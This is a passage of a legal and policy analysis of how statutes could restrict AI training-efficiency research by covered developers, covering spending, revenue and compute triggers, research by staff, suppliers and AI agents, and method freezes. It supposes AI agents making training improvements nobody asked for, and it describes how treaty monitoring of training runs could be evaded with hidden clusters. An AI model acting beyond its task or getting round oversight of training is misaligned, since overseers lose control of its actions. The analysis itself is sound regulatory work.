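The table applies three tests separately: the $1 billion spending test, the states' revenue test, and the states' compute test. The last column shows how the state laws, which combine the revenue and compute tests, would treat each case. The spending figures are for what Ball and Ramakrishnan call covered research and development.

| Invented case | Spending over $1 billion | Revenue over $500 million | Training over 10²⁶ operations | State laws |
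|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer: spends $8 billion, earns $20 billion, largest run 5 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered | Covered | Full duties |
| Startup: plans to spend $1.2 billion this year, earns nothing, largest run 2 × 10²⁵ | Covered | Missed | Missed | No duties |
| Chipmaker with a research arm: spends $600 million, earns $90 billion, largest run 6 × 10²⁵ | Missed | Covered | Missed | No duties |
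| University consortium: spends $200 million, earns nothing itself, largest run 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Missed | Missed | Covered | Lighter duties, or exempt in New York |
| Foreign open-weight developer: spends $400 million, earns $300 million, largest run 2 × 10²⁶ | Missed | Missed | Covered on paper | Lighter duties on paper |

The spending trigger covers the startup because it counts planned spending, so the company would need a licence before it had spent most of the money. A revenue trigger would not cover the startup for as long as investors kept funding it, unless one of them counted as an affiliate.

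Revenue alone would cover the chipmaker, but it would also cover every large supermarket chain, so the states add the compute condition, which excludes the chipmaker. This is a serious omission for a rule on efficiency research, since a chipmaker has good reason to write software that makes training faster on its chips. The spending trigger may not cover the chipmaker even if the budget grows, because it counts activity intended to develop or train advanced models, and the chipmaker could say that its software team's purpose is to sell chips. The legislature could add training software to the definition, but then the trigger would depend more heavily on a description of research.

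Whether to cover the university consortium is a policy choice, because an actor-based rule is partly meant to leave universities free. If the legislature wants them free, it should exempt them explicitly, as New York does, rather than rely on the threshold. A consortium that received its chips as a donation would have spent almost nothing on them, but a clause about groups acting in concert could lead a regulator to add up the member universities' tuition and hospital income, which would put many consortia far above $500 million.

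The foreign developer has released its model's weights, so anyone can download and run the model. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws cover any developer, wherever it is based, whose models people in those states can use. A state can enforce this against a company that wants to sell there, but it has much less power over one with no American assets and would have to take that company's word for how much compute it used. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts or builds on other developers' models is not a frontier developer, so American firms that host the model do not take over its developer's duties.

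A legislature could also combine triggers, covering companies that meet every test or companies that meet any one of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention both versions. Requiring both $1 billion in spending and a training run above 10²⁶ operations would cover only the established developer. Requiring only one of the two would cover everyone in the table except the chipmaker.

### Staying just below a threshold

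A company could spend $950 million every year, just under the $1 billion line, and never need a licence. A company that bought $3 billion of chips could also stay under the line if the statute let it spread the cost over five years, since the chips would add only $600 million to each year's total. An investor might supply computing in return for shares, so that the company paid no cash for it. The statute should therefore value computing at market price, whatever its source, and average spending over several years.

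Splitting the company is harder to do well. A developer with a $2.4 billion research budget would need at least three companies, each spending $800 million. If the three shared code, staff and results, they would look like an integrated enterprise. If they worked separately, each would have only a third of the chips for its largest experiments and would have to repeat some of the others' work. The developer would avoid the licence, but its research would be slower.

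An established developer could not stay under $500 million in revenue without giving up most of its business. A young company could stay under it for some time by giving its product away, or by letting an independent distributor sell the product and pay a small royalty. The test also lags because it uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A company whose revenue rose from $400 million in 2026 to $4 billion in 2027 would not be covered until January 2028.

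Compute is the easiest threshold to stay under. A developer that planned a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations could stop just short of 10²⁶. Even at threefold a year, the lowest published rate of efficiency progress, better methods would make up the difference in about two months. The developer could also use a second model to write training data, since the definition does not clearly count the compute used to produce that data. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Companies that wanted to avoid a research restriction would have a strong reason to keep their models below the threshold.

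A compute ceiling would create a further problem for this trigger. If the law capped training at 10²⁵ operations, nobody could lawfully cross a trigger set at 10²⁶. California's "has trained" wording would still cover companies that had already made runs that large, but no new company would be covered. The trigger would have to be below the ceiling, for example at 10²⁴, and would then cover many more organisations.

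SB 53 sets out useful criteria for choosing among triggers. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, considering how early a developer can tell whether it will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A developer knows its own research budget early, but outsiders cannot easily check how much of it went to covered research. Revenue is simple and already audited, but it is a poor measure of research. Training compute is hard for outsiders to verify today, though this would become much easier if governments monitored large data centres to enforce a compute ceiling. For a rule on efficiency research, research spending seems the best main test because it measures the resources a company puts into the work. A compute test could supplement it if the threshold were below the ceiling.

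### Developers that no trigger covers

The other objection Ball and Ramakrishnan consider is that some groups will fall below every threshold without trying to. They find this more worrying than evasion. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, models well behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon, and a rule for the largest companies would not cover the developers of those models. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that frontier companies would still pose risks of their own and would still need regulation.

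For everyone else, they admit they have no very good answer. If the dangerous work were concentrated in a manageable number of smaller firms, a second set of company rules might cover them. If not, governments might have to restrict who can possess or use such models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. In its findings for SB 53, the California legislature similarly acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary.

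The reply is less convincing for efficiency research. It depends on frontier companies posing special risks, but other companies can also develop cheaper training methods. A twenty-person startup that spent $50 million a year could publish one without coming near any of the three thresholds. So could a spinout, which starts with no revenue and no training runs even if its founders did the same work at a covered developer the month before. Lowering the spending threshold to $50 million would cover both, but it would also cover many ordinary software companies, leaving the regulator with more than a handful of organisations to watch.

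## Research done at, funded by or contracted to a covered developer

A covered developer can get research done outside its own offices by employing a professor one day a week, giving money to a university, or paying a supplier. An actor-based rule can borrow from the list of forbidden assistance in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, but it still has to specify which links make research count as the developer's. The obvious phrases, "at", "funded by" and "contracted to", are all vague.

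### Four meanings of "at"

Research could be "at" a company because it happens on the company's premises, because the researcher is on the company's payroll, because it runs on the company's computers, or because the company supervises it. For a full-time engineer in the company's office, these readings all give the same answer. They differ in three invented cases:

- A professor works for a covered developer on Fridays. For the rest of the week she runs a university laboratory on public grants.
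- An engineer at the developer spends his weekends writing a faster optimiser on his own laptop, and publishes it as open-source software, which anyone may use.
- The developer owns a subsidiary in another country, where forty researchers work on training methods.

| Reading of "at" | Professor's university research | Engineer's weekend project | Foreign subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if affiliates' offices abroad count |
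| Payroll | Covered | Covered | Covered if affiliates' staff count |
| Computers | Not covered unless she uses the developer's chips | Not covered | Covered if the researchers use the parent's chips |
| Supervision | Not covered, unless her own supervision counts as the developer's | Not covered | Covered if the parent directs the work |

A rule that covers research done on a developer's premises is the easiest to check, because an inspector can visit a building. But the developer could avoid it by letting its efficiency team work from home.

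A payroll rule applies to everything a person does, including work outside the developer. The professor could not do efficiency research at her university, although her students, who are not on the payroll, could continue without her. A developer could also disrupt a rival laboratory by hiring its director for one day a month.

A rule that applied to all research run on a covered developer's computers would be too broad. Google trains frontier models and also rents chips to the public, so under this rule a university that rented them would be doing its research "at" Google. The statute would have to exempt paying customers.

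Supervision comes closest to the legislature's concern, which is research that the company directs. It is also the hardest to prove, because a manager can steer a project through conversation alone. The professor is an awkward case here too, because she works for the developer and also supervises her students. The statute should count only the supervision she does in her Friday job.

A better phrase than "at" would be "in the course of work for the developer". American copyright law uses a similar test to decide whether an employer owns what an employee writes. Courts consider whether the job includes that kind of work, whether the employee did it mainly within working hours and at the workplace, and whether the employee meant at least partly to serve the employer. This test would exclude the professor's university research and include the work of a team working from home. The weekend optimiser's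 case is doubtful, because the engineer does the same kind of work all week but did this in his own time and on his own machine.

Ownership can settle the doubtful cases. California's Labor Code generally stops an employer from claiming an invention that an employee made entirely in his own time and without the employer's equipment or trade secrets, unless the invention relates to the employer's business or research. A faster optimiser plainly relates to an AI developer's business. If the engineer's contract gives the developer a claim to the optimiser, the rule can treat it as the developer's research. If the developer gives up the claim, the project is the engineer's own.

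To cover a developer's foreign subsidiary, the statute needs both the affiliate clause from the state laws and the words "in any country", because American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. Even then, American inspectors would have no right to enter the subsidiary's offices, so the government would have to enforce the rule by threatening the parent's licence.

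### What counts as funding

A developer can pay for research under a contract that names the project, the deadline and the owner of the results. It can also buy shares in a startup, which may spend the money on anything. Other funding falls between these, including grants for projects that researchers propose, fellowships for doctoral students, free cloud computing credits, and unrestricted gifts, which a laboratory may spend on any research.

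| Where the line falls | What it covers | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts for a named project | Sponsored research | Grants, gifts, fellowships, credits and shares |
| Any project or proposal the developer selects | Also project grants, and fellowships or credits that the developer awards on the strength of a proposal | Unrestricted gifts and shares |
| Also general support above a set share of the recipient's budget | Also large gifts, large credits and large purchases of new shares | Small sums spread over many groups |
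| Any support at all | Every recipient | Only groups with no money from covered developers |

A rule limited to contracts would be simple to apply but easy to avoid. A developer that wanted cheaper training methods could give $500,000 to a laboratory that publishes only on that subject, without specifying any work. The broadest rule, covering any funding, would bind a whole department if a covered developer had paid for one student's conference ticket.

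Who chooses the project matters more than what the two sides call the payment. A developer that picks ten of 200 proposals for computing credits has decided which research will happen, much as it would by signing a contract. It decides much less if it gives the same credits to a university and the university picks the projects. The same distinction applies to fellowships, depending on who selects the students and whether the selection depends on a research plan.

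The rule should also cover general support large enough that the recipient depends on it, meaning support above a set share of its research budget, perhaps a quarter. The regulator should count support from all covered developers together. Otherwise four of them could each supply 24% of a laboratory's budget, 96% in total, without reaching the threshold.

Any such threshold would leave some useful research unrestricted, because efficiency research can be cheap. Running the eight H100 chips in Barnett's count of innovations for a year would cost about $175,000, at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour. A laboratory with a $3 million budget could accept that much in credits and stay far below a quarter of its budget.

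A developer funds a startup when it buys newly issued shares, but not when it buys existing shares from an early investor, because that money goes to the investor. The banking test for control, 25% of the voting shares, would miss an investor who supplied most of a startup's cash in return for a tenth of its votes. The budget threshold that applies to gifts would cover that investor.

### Two American rules that follow the money

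The United States has twice used its funding to control research that worried people, and the two rules differed greatly in scope. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, sets safety rules for work with recombinant and synthetic DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of genetic material or building them chemically. These rules, the NIH Guidelines, cover research "conducted at or sponsored by" any institution that receives NIH support for this kind of work, including projects that NIH does not fund. In answers to frequently asked questions, NIH (2012) confirmed that support for synthetic work alone brings all of the institution's recombinant and synthetic research under the Guidelines.

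If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can take away its money for such research, including money for projects that complied, or require it to seek approval before starting any. Anyone may report a violation. These penalties give a university a strong reason to police every laboratory on its campus, but they don't affect an organisation that doesn't want NIH money.

That organisation might be a private company that pays for its own genetic research, or an institution whose NIH grants are all for something else, such as surveys of smokers. The Guidelines encourage organisations they don't cover to comply voluntarily. According to NIH's 2012 answers, other federal agencies, including the Department of Energy, may attach the same condition to research that they fund or conduct. Abroad, the Guidelines mostly apply to the projects that NIH funds, not to a foreign institution's other research.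 If the host country has its own rules, the funded project must follow those.

A legislature could copy the NIH Guidelines by restricting efficiency research at every university that takes any money from a covered developer. But the Guidelines mostly set safety rules for biologists and rarely stop their work, so a university loses little by accepting the grant. If a developer's gift brought a campus-wide ban on efficiency research, most universities would probably refuse the gift. That would cut the link between the developer and the university, which some legislators might want, but the university would also lose money for research that nobody wanted to restrict.

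The other rule was a pause on new federal funding. In 2012 two groups made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, and a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research followed (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*). In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would release no new money for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause covered projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make one of these viruses more harmful, or more easily spread through the air, in mammals. The government only encouraged other researchers, including those with existing federal grants, to stop voluntarily.

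Even among federally funded projects, the effect depended on the type of agreement. The U.S. Government (2014) explained that November that it had stopped work funded by contract, but that the pause was voluntary for work funded by grant. NIH initially identified 18 projects that might be affected and asked the scientists in charge to assess whether the pause applied. Agencies settled unclear cases one by one. The pause did not cover computer modelling or experiments that did not produce an infectious virus. The announcement left many researchers unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*.

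The government planned to replace the pause with a permanent policy in less than a year. It took until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them. Until then, a laboratory with private or foreign money could lawfully do the experiments that the government had stopped funding.

A ban on funding by covered developers would still let a laboratory do the same project with a public grant. A developer can cancel a contract more easily than it can recover a grant, so the statute should forbid new payments from a set date and require developers to end existing contracts as soon as their terms allow.

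The 2014 wording also suggests an alternative to the purpose and effect tests for efficiency research. The announcement's "reasonably anticipated" standard depends on what a competent researcher would expect before starting. The government still had to negotiate over 18 projects, but it could at least apply the standard in advance.

### Suppliers

Frontier developers buy training data, training environments and software from other companies. In a training environment, a model practises a simulated task, such as repairing a broken program, and its result is checked automatically. A supplier that works out which tasks teach a model fastest, or which documents a model can skip, is doing efficiency research, whatever it calls the product. Ho suspects that better data account for most of the measured efficiency gain, so a rule that did not cover data suppliers could leave out much of the progress.

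The legislature cannot simply forbid these purchases, because a developer needs data and software for lawful work. It can, however, distinguish existing products from those the developer orders. The NIH Guidelines draw a similar line for human trials of materials that an institution developed with NIH funds. They cover a trial if the institution takes part through a research collaboration or contract, but not if it only provides research materials.

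A ban on commissioned research would need to close some obvious loopholes. A developer might announce that it will pay $20 million for any routine that halves the cost of training. This would fund the research just as well without giving any supplier a research contract, so the rule should cover promises to buy something that does not exist yet. It should also cover subcontractors, because a supplier could accept an order for a dataset and pay a third company to do the research. A chipmaker might send engineers to tune a large customer's training code and include their time in the price of the chips. There would be no separate payment, but the rule could treat the engineers' work as the customer's if the customer directed them.

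Some suppliers would know what research to do for covered developers without being told. A company that sells training environments almost only to five covered developers knows what they want. A test based on the share of its sales that goes to covered developers would cover it, but would also cover data-labelling firms and perhaps chipmakers. It is simpler to leave such suppliers unrestricted and decide separately whether covered developers may buy their products.

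### Research done by AI systems

The phrases so far are worded as if a person does the research. In 2026 that is no longer a safe assumption, although most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, finish a research task without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models for users.

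Agent work has grown faster than the agents' success rate. In June the agents at OpenAI worked fewer hours than the research staff, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By OpenAI's September report, the agents logged 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight hours of human work. By the next report, in November, the figure was 5.7 days per researcher, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A cap on research staff would therefore remove much less work than the number of dismissals suggests.

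iXBT reports that OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the main ideas behind its recent models. But specialists in pre-training, where much efficiency research takes place, said they had developed some solutions with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its own software in May, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company concedes that the amount of code is a poor measure of research. A more relevant measure is a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, in which the model must make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Anthropic's model made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person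 would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

This test is a small-scale version of the kind of efficiency research that produced FlashAttention. It has a fixed goal and a quick way to score each attempt, which suits an AI system. OpenAI's 25% success rate on model-serving software suggests that real production code is much harder for agents.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes broader measures and gives a snapshot of them. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company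 measured.

Outsiders have little means of confirming these numbers. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out that no standard method exists and that companies risk using AI systems to judge work that AI systems did. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has had unusually good access to Anthropic. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for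 automated research.

Whatever the exact figures, a statute that forbids a developer's "employees" or "researchers" to do efficiency research would leave its AI agents free to do it. The rule should instead make the developer responsible for whatever AI agents do on its behalf, as it would be for its staff. It should apply wherever the agents run and whoever built them, since a developer could rent chips or use a competitor's model.

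Agents may also find improvements that nobody asked for. An agent that has to finish a safety experiment by evening might speed up the training code. With tens of thousands of agents, this would happen often, and a developer could not prevent every case. Punishing the developer for each one would in practice forbid using agents. A more workable rule would require the developer to report the improvement and not use it, and would punish the developer for using or concealing it.

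### Research that customers do with a developer's model

Suppose a doctoral student with no connection to OpenAI or Anthropic pays for one of their models and asks it to make her training code twice as fast. The model does nearly all the work, and it runs on the developer's computers. If AI work counts as the developer's research, and research on the developer's computers is "at" the developer, then the developer has done forbidden research.

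Counting it that way would affect a very large number of people. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accounts for 4.5% of all public contributions to GitHub, the main site for sharing software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is about 2.6 million contributions a week. Most have nothing to do with AI training, but the developer would have to inspect all of its customers' work to find those that do, and refuse them. Whenever the student used the best available tools, a private company would then be enforcing the kind of ban on a research topic that an actor-based rule is meant to avoid.

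Leaving customers out also has a drawback, because they can buy much of the research labour that the rule denies the developer. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at the company's list prices. A startup could give twenty researchers the same amount of agent use for $12 million over 250 working days. It might not have the newest internal models, but it would be free to ask its agents for cheaper training methods.

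Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a related question about laws that apply to models above a compute threshold. If such a model does much of the work of discovering a new network design, should a smaller model built with that design also be covered? They ask whether the answer should change if people or other models contributed a lot too, and what should happen if the smaller model then discovers a further design. A rule about companies can avoid tracing ideas back in this way, because it depends only on whom the model was working for.

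The student was using the model for herself. She chose the task, paid the normal price, and owns the result. The answer would change if the developer had suggested the task, given her free use in exchange for the code, or sent its own engineers to help. Otherwise, a developer could get the research it wanted by asking a friendly customer to order it. The developer may also learn something about efficient training from customer conversations, but that falls under the question of what it may bring in from outside.

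### A sample clause

A statute could set out the distinctions above as follows. The law would need to define "restricted research" elsewhere, and the definition could start from research that a competent person would reasonably expect to make training substantially cheaper.

> A covered developer may not conduct, fund or commission restricted research. It conducts research if (a) a person does the research, in any country, in the course of work for the developer or an affiliate; (b) the developer or an affiliate directs the research, or has a right to own its results or see them before the public; or (c) an AI system does the research while working for the developer or an affiliate. It funds research if it gives money, computing or other support to (a) a project or proposal that it selected, or (b) a group or company that gets more than a quarter of its yearly research budget, at market value,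 from covered developers combined. It commissions research if it pays, or promises to pay, for the research or for a product that does not yet exist and cannot be made without the research. This includes work by subcontractors. A customer's use of a product on terms open to the public is not the developer's research, unless the developer chose the task or has a right to the results.

In the table below, every project is restricted research, and "forbidden" means that the developer has broken the rule.

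| Case | Result | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's Friday work for the developer | Forbidden | 2(a) |
| Her university research on public grants | Allowed | None applies |
| Engineer's weekend optimiser | Forbidden while the developer has a claim to it | 2(b) |
| Foreign subsidiary's training research | Forbidden | 2(a) |
| Fellowship for which the developer picked the student's proposal | Forbidden | 3(a) |
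| $175,000 of credits to a $3 million laboratory, which chooses the projects | Allowed | Below 3(b) |
| New shares that supply 40% of a startup's research budget | Forbidden | 3(b) |
| Training environments made to order | Forbidden | 4 |
| Dataset already on sale | Allowed | None applies |
| Chipmaker's engineers tuning code under the developer's direction | Forbidden | 2(b) |
| Agent's unrequested speed-up of training code | Forbidden | 2(c) |
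| Doctoral student's request to a public model | Allowed | 5 |

The result for the unrequested speed-up is too harsh, for the reason given earlier, so paragraph 2(c) needs an exception for a developer that promptly reports the improvement and does not use it.

Whether an engineer's spare-time efficiency research is lawful depends on a private contract, so a developer could make it lawful by giving up all claims to the work. That would be acceptable for one engineer. But if fifty engineers on an efficiency team all did this research in their spare time, and the company gave them Mondays off, the regulator would have to argue under paragraph 2(b) that the developer was directing them.

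A startup the developer invests in is a harder case. The developer may hold only a tenth of the votes and have no say over what the startup studies, but it still breaks the rule if the startup starts doing efficiency research. Before investing, it would therefore demand a promise that the startup will not do any. The promise would have to bind the whole company, because otherwise the startup could spend the developer's money on salaries and other investors' money on the research. In practice the rule would then cover startups far below the trigger, though they could avoid it by finding other investors.

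Paragraph 3(b) also depends on what counts as a group. A gift of $500,000 is half the budget of a laboratory that spends $1 million a year but 1% of the budget of a department that spends $50 million, so universities would have a reason to report the whole department as the group. The statute could define a group as the smallest unit with its own leader and its own accounts, but a university could still enlarge the group by combining the accounts of several laboratories.

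## Ideas, code and companies brought in from outside

A rule that stops a covered developer from doing, funding or commissioning efficiency research still lets it adopt what other people discover. A transfer happens when a method, code, data or know-how passes from an outside group to a covered developer. If transfers are not restricted, the developer can keep making efficiency gains after its own research stops.

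Suppose a university group with no funding from any covered developer publishes a new optimiser that cuts the compute needed to train a model by 30%. A developer that adopts it and keeps training at the ceiling gets 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43, times as much effective compute. Three such methods in a year would multiply effective compute by about 2.9, close to the lowest published rate of progress, even if the developer's own researchers discovered nothing.

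The developer's engineers could learn about the optimiser from the paper, or get it by updating to a version of an open-source training library that includes it. The authors might found a startup that makes the optimiser work better at large scale. The developer could then license the improved version, hire two of the authors, or buy the startup.

### Producing, acquiring and using

A law might forbid a covered developer to "carry out, pay for or bring in" efficiency research. "Bring in" could mean reading about a method, buying it or running it. The drafters should distinguish between a ban on producing new restricted knowledge, a ban on acquiring it from others and a ban on using it to train models.

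| Step | Ban on producing | Ban on acquiring | Ban on using | Evidence for an inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the paper | Allowed | Forbidden if the ban covers public knowledge | Allowed | Almost none |
| Updates the library | Allowed | Forbidden if the ban covers public knowledge | Allowed unless a training run uses the optimiser | Records of software versions, settings of each run |
| Licenses the refined version | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed unless a training run uses it | Contract, payments, delivered code |
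| Hires two authors | Allowed, but they must stop their research | Unclear | Allowed | Payroll, but nothing on what they tell colleagues |
| Buys the startup | Allowed, but the startup must stop its research | Forbidden | Allowed | Merger filings, share registers |

A ban on producing efficiency research would hinder the developer more than the table suggests. Since ideas often fail at scale, a careful developer would test the optimiser in larger runs and adjust its settings before relying on it. Those tests are research that a competent person would expect to make training cheaper, so a strict regulator could let the developer read the paper but block the tests it needs before using the method. The developer could get round this by licensing the refined version from the startup, which would already have done the tests with its own money.

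If a developer hires the authors or buys their startup, the same ban makes both the authors and the startup stop their efficiency research, because the authors become the developer's staff and the startup becomes its affiliate. The developer gets everything they have already worked out, but they can no longer make new discoveries that outsiders could use.

If the law bans using a method, it doesn't matter where the method came from. A developer may know all about an optimiser and own the company that refined it, and breaks the law only when it uses the optimiser to train a model. The evidence is in the training code, the settings and the log of the run.

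### Why a ban on reading would fail

An engineer cannot tell whether a paper describes a restricted method until she has read at least part of it. If she read it at home on her phone or heard about it from a friend, an inspector would find no trace. Finding the paper on her work laptop would not show that she had used the method. She also cannot unlearn it, so the regulator's only remedy would be to keep her away from training work.

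AI models also learn from papers, because developers train them on text from the web. If the developer left the university's paper in its training data, its model could probably explain the optimiser and write the code for it. To comply with a reading ban, the developer would have to remove research on efficient training from the data. Its models would then be less useful to the universities and startups that an actor-based rule is supposed to leave alone.

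Some American companies do limit what their engineers read, telling them to avoid patents because a court can triple the damages against a company that knowingly infringed one. Most engineers can do their jobs without reading patents, but people who build, test and secure AI models need to follow the research. A reading ban in the United States would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda to them.

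The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues avoids the problem by forbidding publication too, which an actor-based rule leaves free.

A ban on acquiring outside knowledge can still work if it covers only what isn't public, such as unpublished results and private code, because transfers of these usually leave a record in contracts and payments. It may be needed even alongside a ban on using that knowledge, since a developer might pay for a method it couldn't yet train with if it expected the restriction to end or the regulator to approve the method. Startups hoping to be paid by covered developers would then have a reason to do efficiency research that nobody had commissioned.

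### The approved list in the MIRI draft

A method freeze lets engineers read anything but controls which methods go into large training runs. There are far fewer such runs than readers, and each needs many chips. The MIRI treaty's Whitelist governs runs between 10²² operations, where monitoring starts, and 10²⁴, above which the treaty prohibits training. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster the drafters would leave unmonitored, would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

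Once the American and Chinese inspectors had checked the code against the list, both would have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse or demand changes. During the run, the treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and could order a pause if the model showed worrying capabilities.

If the developer submitted a run that used the university's optimiser, the inspectors would refuse it because the optimiser was not on the list, whether the developer had found the optimiser in a paper or bought the company. The developer could switch to a listed optimiser or ask the technical body to add the new one.

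Scher and colleagues also treat an unlisted method as evidence that somebody has done restricted research. That inference depends on the treaty's ban applying to everyone. Under an actor-based rule the university's research is lawful, so an unlisted optimiser in the code shows that the developer wanted to use it, but not who invented it. To enforce a ban on producing such methods as well, a regulator could require the developer to log every technique in its training code and the paper, library or contract it came from. A developer that had made a discovery in secret could still look for a similar paper and cite that instead.

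The review would still make secret research less valuable. Scher expects that people who break a research ban would experiment on small hidden clusters and then want larger, monitored ones for the full training run, where reviewers could spot the new method. The review would not catch a method that the developer both tested and used on hidden chips. Scher suggests automating the review so that reviewers don't have to see the company's secrets.

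The regulator could also set a cutoff date instead of using a list. The developer might be allowed any technique published before 1 January 2027, for example, and nobody would have to judge techniques one by one. If the date never moved, the developer could not use any later technique, even one that made models safer. If the date moved forward, always two years behind the present, the developer would improve as fast as the outside field but two years late. With efficiency improving threefold a year, its methods would always be about one-ninth as efficient as the best public ones.

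### Updates, security fixes and data

Much of the software in a training run comes from outside the company, including open-source libraries, compilers (programs that translate code into instructions for a chip) and chipmakers' drivers. This software changes often. Suppose the maintainers of a library add an optimiser as an option in version 8 and make it the default in version 9. A developer that installs version 8 doesn't have to use the optimiser, but one that installs version 9 and keeps the default settings will train with it, perhaps without noticing.

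FlashAttention spread much this way. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, has included it since version 2.0 in 2023, and the library's standard attention function automatically chooses among the available routines. A freeze should therefore list techniques rather than software versions, and inspectors should check which options a run actually switches on. The regulator could excuse a developer that did not notice a changed default but reported the mistake promptly, as it could with an AI agent's unrequested speed-up.

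Freezing versions would also leave known security holes open. In April 2025, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed a flaw that let a malicious model file run an attacker's code on the computer that loaded it. Version 2.6 contained the fix, along with months of unrelated changes. A developer that could not install 2.6 would have had to copy the fix into its older version and test the result.

The MIRI draft lists techniques, so most security fixes would pass. A fix that altered a listed technique could take longer, because the United States or China could veto the change to the list. The emergency powers of the technical body's head don't extend to the Whitelist. A national regulator could let developers install any security fix at once and review it within thirty days. Reviewers would mainly need to check that the fix didn't include a training improvement.

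Chipmakers' software is harder to freeze. A new chip usually needs new drivers and libraries, and these are often faster too, so a developer can't use the chip without getting the speed-up. If the freeze protects only a ceiling on operations, it can leave this software out and list only techniques that change how many operations a run needs, such as network designs and optimisers. If the legislature also wants to protect a limit on cluster size, it would do better to lower that limit as the software improves than to freeze the software.

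A developer can gain efficiency from better data without changing its code. Suppose a startup filters a collection of documents so that a model learns as much from 30% fewer words, and sells the result. A developer that bought the dataset would save about as much compute as one that adopted the optimiser, and an inspector comparing its code with the list would see nothing new. If Ho is right about how much data matters, this is a serious gap. Scher concedes that data improvements could be difficult to detect or even to define. He suggests simpler limits, such as caps on the share of AI-written data or rules on which subjects the data may cover. These would not restrict the startup's dataset, which contains only ordinary documents.

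### Deals that take the staff and the licence

Companies could get around a ban on buying other companies, because since 2024 large technology companies have often got most of what they wanted from a startup without buying it. The large company pays for a licence to the startup's technology and hires its founders and much of its staff. The startup survives as a separate company, usually with less to do. Lawyers and journalists call this a reverse acquihire, after the older practice of buying a company mainly for its employees. Hutchinson (2026), in the *Harvard Business Law Review*, calls it a "pracquisition" and also gives the name HALO, for "Hire and License Out".

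Microsoft made an early deal of this kind in March 2024. It paid Inflection AI $620 million to license its models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring of its staff, according to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. The founders and 70 employees moved to Microsoft. The deal worked much like a sale for Inflection's investors. Inflection used the fee to pay them off, and some got back 1.5 times what they had put in, according to a Reuters report relayed in IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement*.

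In June 2024, Amazon hired the founders of Adept AI and about 66% of its employees. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, which Hutchinson puts at $2.7 billion. Google later hired the two co-founders of Windsurf, a coding startup, and members of its research team. Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) criticised the Windsurf deal in a letter to the antitrust authorities. According to LexisNexis, Meta spent $15 billion to hire the chief executive of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, without acquiring the firm.

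The largest licence-and-hire deal involved Nvidia and Groq, a startup that designs chips for running finished models. Nvidia described it to investors as a "non-exclusive licensing agreement". *How Groq-Nvidia Suit Tests Venture Capital Exit Math* (Dubin, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Nvidia disclosed a price of $17 billion for the licence and the hiring of certain employees. Two former Groq engineers are suing Groq. Antena 3's *Nvidia, în centrul unui proces*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports their claim that Nvidia hired almost all of Groq's engineers, up to 200 people. It also reports a separate $3 billion pool of Nvidia shares for engineers who moved. Groq calls the suit baseless.

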